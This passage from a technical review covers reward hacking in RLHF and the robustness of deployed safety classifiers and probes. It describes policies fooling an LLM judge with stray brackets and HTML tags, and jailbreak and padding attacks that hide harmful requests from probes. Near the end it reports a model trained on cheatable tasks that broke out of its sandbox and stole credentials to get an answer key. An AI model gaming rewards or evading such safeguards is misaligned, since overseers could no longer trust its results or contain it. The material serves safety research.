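The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a graded score, because CSRM also follows unfamiliar safety policies better than Llama Guard does. On exchanges judged under such policies, CSRM's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.95, while Llama Guard's was 0.84. A cleaner test would train one model on CSRM's score and another on the same score rounded to 0 or 1. The results support graded rewards for learning to balance safety and helpfulness, but Jiang and colleagues did not study reward hacking,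 so there is little evidence here about whether such rewards are harder to cheat.

### Narrow peaks in the reward

Graded rewards also let a policy climb towards errors in the reward, including the narrow peaks that Ackermann and colleagues blame for much reward hacking. If true quality has a finite Lipschitz constant L, they prove a lower bound on the error that such peaks cause.

Call two answers a sharp pair if they are at most δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer the better one with a probability of at most σ(Lδ). The proxy implies a probability above σ(K). The average extra loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at least twice the square of their difference. If a share P of the pairs that the policy writes are sharp, and K is larger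 than Lδ, the reward model's loss must therefore exceed that of the true reward by at least

2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P.

Suppose that two answers differ only in their formatting, with L = 1 and δ = 0.5. Their true rewards are at most 0.5 apart, so people choose the better one at most 62% of the time. If the proxy scores them 3 points apart, it predicts that people choose the higher-scoring one at least 95% of the time. These probabilities differ by at least 0.33, which adds at least 0.22 to the loss for such a pair. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the overall loss is at least 0.022 too high. With a gap of 1 point instead of 3, this overall minimum falls to 0.002.

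### Penalising the gradient

Instead of changing the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues train the policy to avoid its narrow peaks. They maximise

average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²,

where the gradient shows how the average reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact top of any peak the gradient is zero, so the penalty there is zero too. It affects the way up. If two peaks are equally high but one is ten times narrower, its sides are about ten times as steep and the penalty on them is about a hundred times as large.

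Optimizing this objective requires the gradient of the squared gradient, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly. The researchers approximate it by computing the ordinary gradient, moving the parameters slightly in that direction, computing the gradient again on the same sampled answers, and dividing the difference by the size of the move. In their experiments on difficult maths problems, this approximation lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

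The penalty favours policies whose average reward barely falls when their parameters change slightly. To connect this to sharp pairs, Ackermann and colleagues also assume that answers follow a Gaussian distribution around an average answer, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually from one answer to the next. Text does not obviously meet either condition, and a proxy that jumps between whole marks violates the second. The case for using the method on language models therefore depends mostly on experiments.

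### Results on summaries, instructions and maths

Their first experiments used reference resets instead of the explicit penalty. This existing technique regularly replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model took the place of a human judge.

In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient jumped after each reset and shrank once the reward stopped rising. As the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to changes in its parameters, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's answers. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which stayed at about 82%. Resets also loosen the KL penalty, but weakening the penalty alone never worked as well, so the looser penalty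 doesn't fully explain the gain.

Ackermann and colleagues then tested the explicit penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward. For general instructions, they used a trained reward model, and the table shows how often the policy's answer beat a reference answer. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
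|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths, language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

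The gradient penalty did best in every row. It made the most difference with the judge, a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response with a whole number from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to write unnecessary brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge, and the gradient grew as the hacking began.

The judge's rewards also show that coarse levels don't prevent hacking. They had only five values, yet training on them without a penalty cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The fixed rule was even sharper, since it checked whether the final answer matched and added some reward for correct formatting. Without a penalty, it still led to better policies than the judge did with the gradient penalty, so the accuracy of the reward mattered more here than its smoothness.

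On MATH, a harder set of problems graded by a fixed rule, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest held steady. Ackermann and colleagues consider this neglect of hard questions a form of reward hacking. But the policy didn't need to exploit errors in the rule to do it, so narrow peaks in a mistaken reward are an unlikely explanation. The penalty may also help simply by making training more stable.

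### Where the argument stops

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that true quality may not be Lipschitz in maths, where one digit can separate a right answer from a wrong one. A large difference in reward between two similar answers can then be correct, and avoiding it would mean avoiding a real improvement.

They also warn that the penalty may favour broad regions where the proxy is wrong. A bias towards long answers is a likely example. Each extra sentence may add only a little reward, so the gradient would be small even though the proxy is wrong. They did not see this in their own experiments.

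The method smooths the policy's optimisation but doesn't change the reward model. The next policy can still find the reward model's peaks, as can a system that generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also transform the reward before the policy sees it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw reward r with

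σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer. They call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR.

PAR flattens the reward at the top of its range. When an answer's score rises from equal to the reference to one point above it, the transformed reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73. When the score rises from five points above to six, the transformed reward rises only from 0.993 to 0.998. Fu and colleagues find that hacking is most likely at high rewards, so they want the policy to gain little from raising them further. The transformation doesn't depend on how similar two answers are, so it flattens high rewards whether they come from narrow peaks, broad mistakes or real improvements.

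They tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, trained with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second model, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will earn. After one pass through the data, they measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, correcting for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
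| Average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from bounding the reward, because linear rescaling, which has no S-curve, did nearly as well as PAR. Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the running average, so they could rise as the policy earned higher rewards. In a separate test, lower fixed ceilings reduced hacking. The shape of the curve still made some difference, since one that was flat at first and rose steeply later led to slow learning and then to hacking.

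PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that bounded rewards work partly by making the critic's predictions more stable. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can undo much of the flattening.

### Updates that a small error would reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a certified radius to the reward model's weights. Its method, SignCert-PO, uses each answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average for its group. If the sign of the advantage is wrong, the policy moves in the wrong direction.

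The last layer of a reward model computes w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers that represents the answer. If h̄ is the group's average list, an answer's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing the weights w by a distance ε can change A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, so the sign is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

This is the same m/L certificate, with the advantage as the margin m and the reward model's weights as the input. It doesn't bound how much the reward changes when the text changes.

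SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.02 and an answer is a distance of 10 from the group's average. If its advantage is 0.5, then Δ is 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.6. If its advantage is 0.1, then Δ is 0.01 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The researchers choose ε so that a set share of the answers in each batch have negative multipliers and are trained against the reward model's scores. In one experiment this share was 40%.

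SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of task and model. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, its summaries beat the human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary training. But in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, ordinary training reached 62% with the same model, task and judge. The two teams used different training settings, and that difference had as large an effect as the new method. SignCert-PO also failed to prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

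The reward model can be badly wrong even when Δ is large, because it may overrate an answer by a wide margin. Δ was still a useful warning sign in the experiments. Answers with larger radii more often had the same sign of advantage under the larger reward model used as judge. They also kept their signs more often when the researchers added noise to the text embeddings, so stability under changed weights was associated with some stability under changed inputs.

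### Smoothing the score within an answer

A reward model can produce a score after every token of an answer, but ordinary training uses only the last one. The earlier scores are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes them meaningful by adding two penalties to training, the squared difference between scores at neighbouring tokens and the squared difference between each score and the final one. Ideally, each score then becomes a forecast of the final score, given the answer so far.

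For a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared jump in score fell from 9.18 to 0.06. Scores taken halfway through two answers predicted which one people preferred 85% of the time, up from 51%. Accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5%.

A good forecast must still change sharply when a decisive token arrives. In one example, an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The ordinary model's scores moved up and down throughout, while the new model's score dropped sharply at the error. A penalty that is too strong suppresses such drops. When Nikulkov used only the penalty on neighbouring tokens, at 100 times its usual strength, accuracy at the end fell to 87.3%.

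This kind of smoothness applies to a single answer as it grows, so two complete answers that differ by one early word can still get very different scores. An inserted "not" can change every later score. In a training test with PPO, a language model judged the resulting policy to be about as good as one trained with an ordinary reward model, preferring each in about a third of comparisons. The test measured overall quality, not reward hacking. The practical benefit was that the reward model could also serve as PPO's critic, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

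### A Lipschitz bound on the reward model

None of these methods enforces a limit on how fast the reward can change with the text. Fu and colleagues review other ways to make reward models robust, including ensembles, averaged weights, penalties on internal values and extra training data, but they mention no reward model with an enforced Lipschitz bound. The closest method in their experiments added a squared penalty during reward-model training, which discourages large values but doesn't cap the slope. It did not prevent reward hacking, and the policy's win rate was 0%.

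A direct test would train one policy against a reward model with an enforced bound and another against an unbounded model trained on the same preferences, then compare the policies' true quality over a long training run. The experimenters would have to report the bound relative to the spread of the rewards, since rescaling the rewards changes the bound. They would also need a bounded transformer that judges answers well, but the models Newhouse and colleagues trained lost much of their accuracy under tight bounds.

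### Training away from the blocking threshold

A graded classifier score can also help train a language model to work with the filter that will check its answers. If the filter's threshold is 0.5 and training rewards the model only for getting past it, an answer that scores 0.49 for harm earns the same reward as one that scores 0.02. Training then does nothing to push answers further below the threshold, even though the filter makes most of its mistakes near it.

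Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a method called Boundary Guidance, with the reward

helpfulness + |t − 0.5|,

where t is the classifier's score for harm. An answer that scores 0.49 earns 0.01 from the second term, and one that scores 0.02 earns 0.48. A clearly harmful answer at 0.95 also earns 0.45, because the filter can be relied on to block it. They prove that the system as a whole is least useful at the threshold if two conditions hold: showing an answer gets no better as its score rises, and blocking it gets no worse.

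This training widens the typical margin m in the certificate m/L but doesn't change the classifier's Lipschitz constant L. It needs a score that varies, because if the classifier gives nearly every answer a score close to 0 or 1, the second term is almost always about 0.5 and there is little to learn from.

Ball and Haupt trained four models on a mixture of jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged the responses a user would see, with each blocked answer replaced by a refusal. Each table cell shows the score before and after training.

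| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, with little change in helpfulness. But each result comes from a single training run and compares the trained model with the original model behind the same filter. A model trained only to get past the filter would be a better comparison, since it would show how much using the distance from the threshold adds.

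The policy can also satisfy the second term by refusing, because a refusal scores as clearly safe. Without the helpfulness reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. When ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller classifier, was the only source of reward, the 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant relied more heavily on the filter. When a prompt looked harmful, this variant rewarded the model for more harmful answers, on the assumption that the filter would catch them. The filter missed some, and the 14B model's harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the main method carries a similar risk, because if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, training may steer the model towards it.

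## What deployed classifiers and graders show

Most of the filters and reward models in the experiments so far were research prototypes, but companies have also paid people to attack the safeguards on their commercial chatbots. Those safeguards combine a smooth design with a discontinuous one by computing a graded score internally and showing the user only a hard decision.

### A running score and a hard stop

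*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the user's prompt. After each token of Claude's answer, another estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If an estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

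The system can't undo a stop, so the decision depends on the highest estimate so far. Long answers are therefore more likely to cause a false alarm. If the estimate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of accidentally crossing the threshold at each token, the system will wrongly stop about 1% of 1,000-token answers.

The training data came from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models wrote examples of each kind, then translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

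Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying. None got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

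A later version of Anthropic's classifiers was much less strict. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a week-long public test in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the system. Four got answers to all eight of the test's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

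### Averaging over tokens

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, et al., 2026) describes the successor, which adds an activation probe. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to produce a logit. Since Claude computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The paper estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion.

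During training, the probe averages its logits over 16 tokens. Suppose that 15 tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 12. With a threshold of 0, the single high value would stop the answer, but the average is only −3. If all 16 tokens had logits of 2, the average would be 2 and the system would stop the answer. In use, the probe replaces this with an exponential moving average,

new average = α × current logit + (1 − α) × old average,

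which requires storing only one number.

Changing one token's logit moves the 16-token average by a sixteenth as much, but inserting one word can still change the logits of every later token.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks succeeded least often with an averaging window of around 16 tokens, and more often with no averaging or much longer windows. In training, they also gave more weight to the tokens with the highest averages, in proportion to exp(average/τ). Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 50%, because one of the two answers is harmful. The weighting lets the probe give the opening a low score and raise the score only when the harm appears.

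They also compared graded and yes-or-no training labels. The probe performed about as well with plain labels as with probabilities from a larger classifier.

### Harmful requests in long prompts

Averaging over too many tokens can hide an attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses. Some of the test prompts were about a million tokens long and consisted mostly of ordinary computer code. Only one of the probes below had long prompts in its training data.

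| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up 0.02% of a prompt with 900,000 tokens. Even if each of its tokens had a logit 50 points higher than the rest, the plain average would rise by only 0.01. This average is the least sensitive of the five scores to any one token's score, so an attacker can hide a harmful request with padding. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but with so many tokens, some harmless ones will score high by chance.

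The short window fixes most of this, but so does training on long prompts. That reduced the share of attacks the weighted average missed from 87.9% to 1.3% without changing how it combined the scores, though training cost 22 times as much.

Neither remedy made the probes robust to rewritten requests. When a language model disguised harmful requests as stories, the 10-token probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

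### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

Both companies have also combined a probe with a classifier that needs more compute, which is called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues tested one with two thresholds. It allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

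Anthropic's cascade never blocks on the probe's score alone. If the probe's logit passes a low threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the prompt and the answer so far. The system then computes

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit,

and compares it with a second threshold. About 5.5% of traffic reached this stage.

The cascade makes the final score discontinuous even though both classifiers compute graded scores. Suppose the system runs the stronger classifier only when the probe's logit is above −1, and blocks an exchange when the final logit is above 0. Take an exchange to which the stronger classifier would give a logit of 5. If the probe's logit is −1.01, the system allows the exchange without running the stronger classifier. If it is −0.99, the final logit is 1.7 and the system blocks the exchange. The jump helps because the system adds the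 stronger classifier's information at that point, not because it hides a gradient from an attacker.

An attack that stays below the first threshold never reaches the stronger classifier, so the probe has to catch nearly all attacks. It can be overcautious, because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their logits stopped more attacks than using either alone.

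### Results against human attackers

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack each one. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
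| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses only about 1% as much computation as the model it protects.

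The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none would still be 12%. The researchers also changed the payments, half the questions and the protected model between tests.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. But a newer version of the original design, shown in the table's first row, refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop didn't require the new architecture.

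No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested safeguards from several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that its experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. One system took them 10 minutes, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. More recent results are just as uneven:

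- The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.
- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while attackers could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

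These tests measure whole systems, including the language model's own training to refuse, so they can't show what the shape of a classifier's score contributes. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. The models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

### Data, size and context

Neither Anthropic nor Google reports an experiment that isolates the effect of a smooth score, but their papers do offer evidence about other causes.

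Context is one of them. Attackers had defeated the original system by scattering a request through a computer program, or by having Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The prompt or the answer could look harmless alone, but less so when a classifier read them together. In the table above, the classifier that read both had less than half the vulnerability rate of the separate classifiers. This could also be chance, since at the older rate, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about a fifth of the time. The new system also used a larger model to check answers.

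Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed false-alarm rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data, or were trained on examples rewritten in more ways.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, put numbers on this for probes. They trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one task, the probe had to tell false statements from true ones. For the Qwen2.5 family of models, its error roughly followed

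error = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), with F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the language model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. F is the lowest error that a model of that size can reach, however many labels the developers collect.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.14. Using a million labels would lower the error to 0.10. Keeping 10,000 labels but using a model with 72 billion parameters would lower it to 0.08. Error depended on size in a similar way in the other five tasks, which included spotting harmful requests inside jailbreaks, but with different constants.

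This measure of error depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. Making the score steeper or flatter afterwards would not change the ranking, so none of these gains come from the steepness of the final sigmoid. The larger models' scores may also respond differently to small changes in the text, but Wu and Wei did not measure this.

### When attackers see only the decision

In February 2026, researchers at AISI reported automated attacks that jailbroke deployed classifiers using only whether the classifier flagged each input. Hiding the score is therefore not enough to protect a text classifier, as label-only attacks had already shown for image classifiers.

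An attacker who learns only from flags has to set off many of them. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly do so, investigating them, and updating the classifiers when their attempts reveal a weakness. An update can also make what the attacker has learned obsolete. In Anthropic's public test, by contrast, the classifiers stayed the same all week, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough.

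Attackers who use a single account should be easy to spot from their refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who had joined the paid programme just for free access to Claude. That threshold is a hundred times the refusal rate for ordinary traffic. Attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts would be harder to detect, so this defence also depends on how easily people can open new ones.

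### Passing the test without doing the task

The payments in Anthropic's first bounty programme worked like a pass-or-fail reward. A language model compared each answer with a list of expected details, and a question counted as answered if the score reached half that of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited this grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Some asked for very long answers, which gained points through their length. Others reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Many passing answers were probably much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggested.

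A language model can exploit an automated test in the same way during reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs also earns 1, even if it can't do anything else. The jump between pass and fail doesn't prevent this, because the program does pass every test.

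In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on, all taken from the company's real training runs. The model learned to cheat on them. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

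This compares one model before and after training, not rewards with few and many levels. But finer grading would not have removed the incentive to steal the answer key, because copied answers earn full marks on any scale. The discretised rewards in earlier experiments helped when the differences within a level were meaningless, which is a separate problem from a test that can be passed by cheating.

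The cheating was also hard to detect from the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model appeared well behaved on tests that had no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues recommend searching each training task for loopholes before using it and monitoring what models do during training.

In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour.
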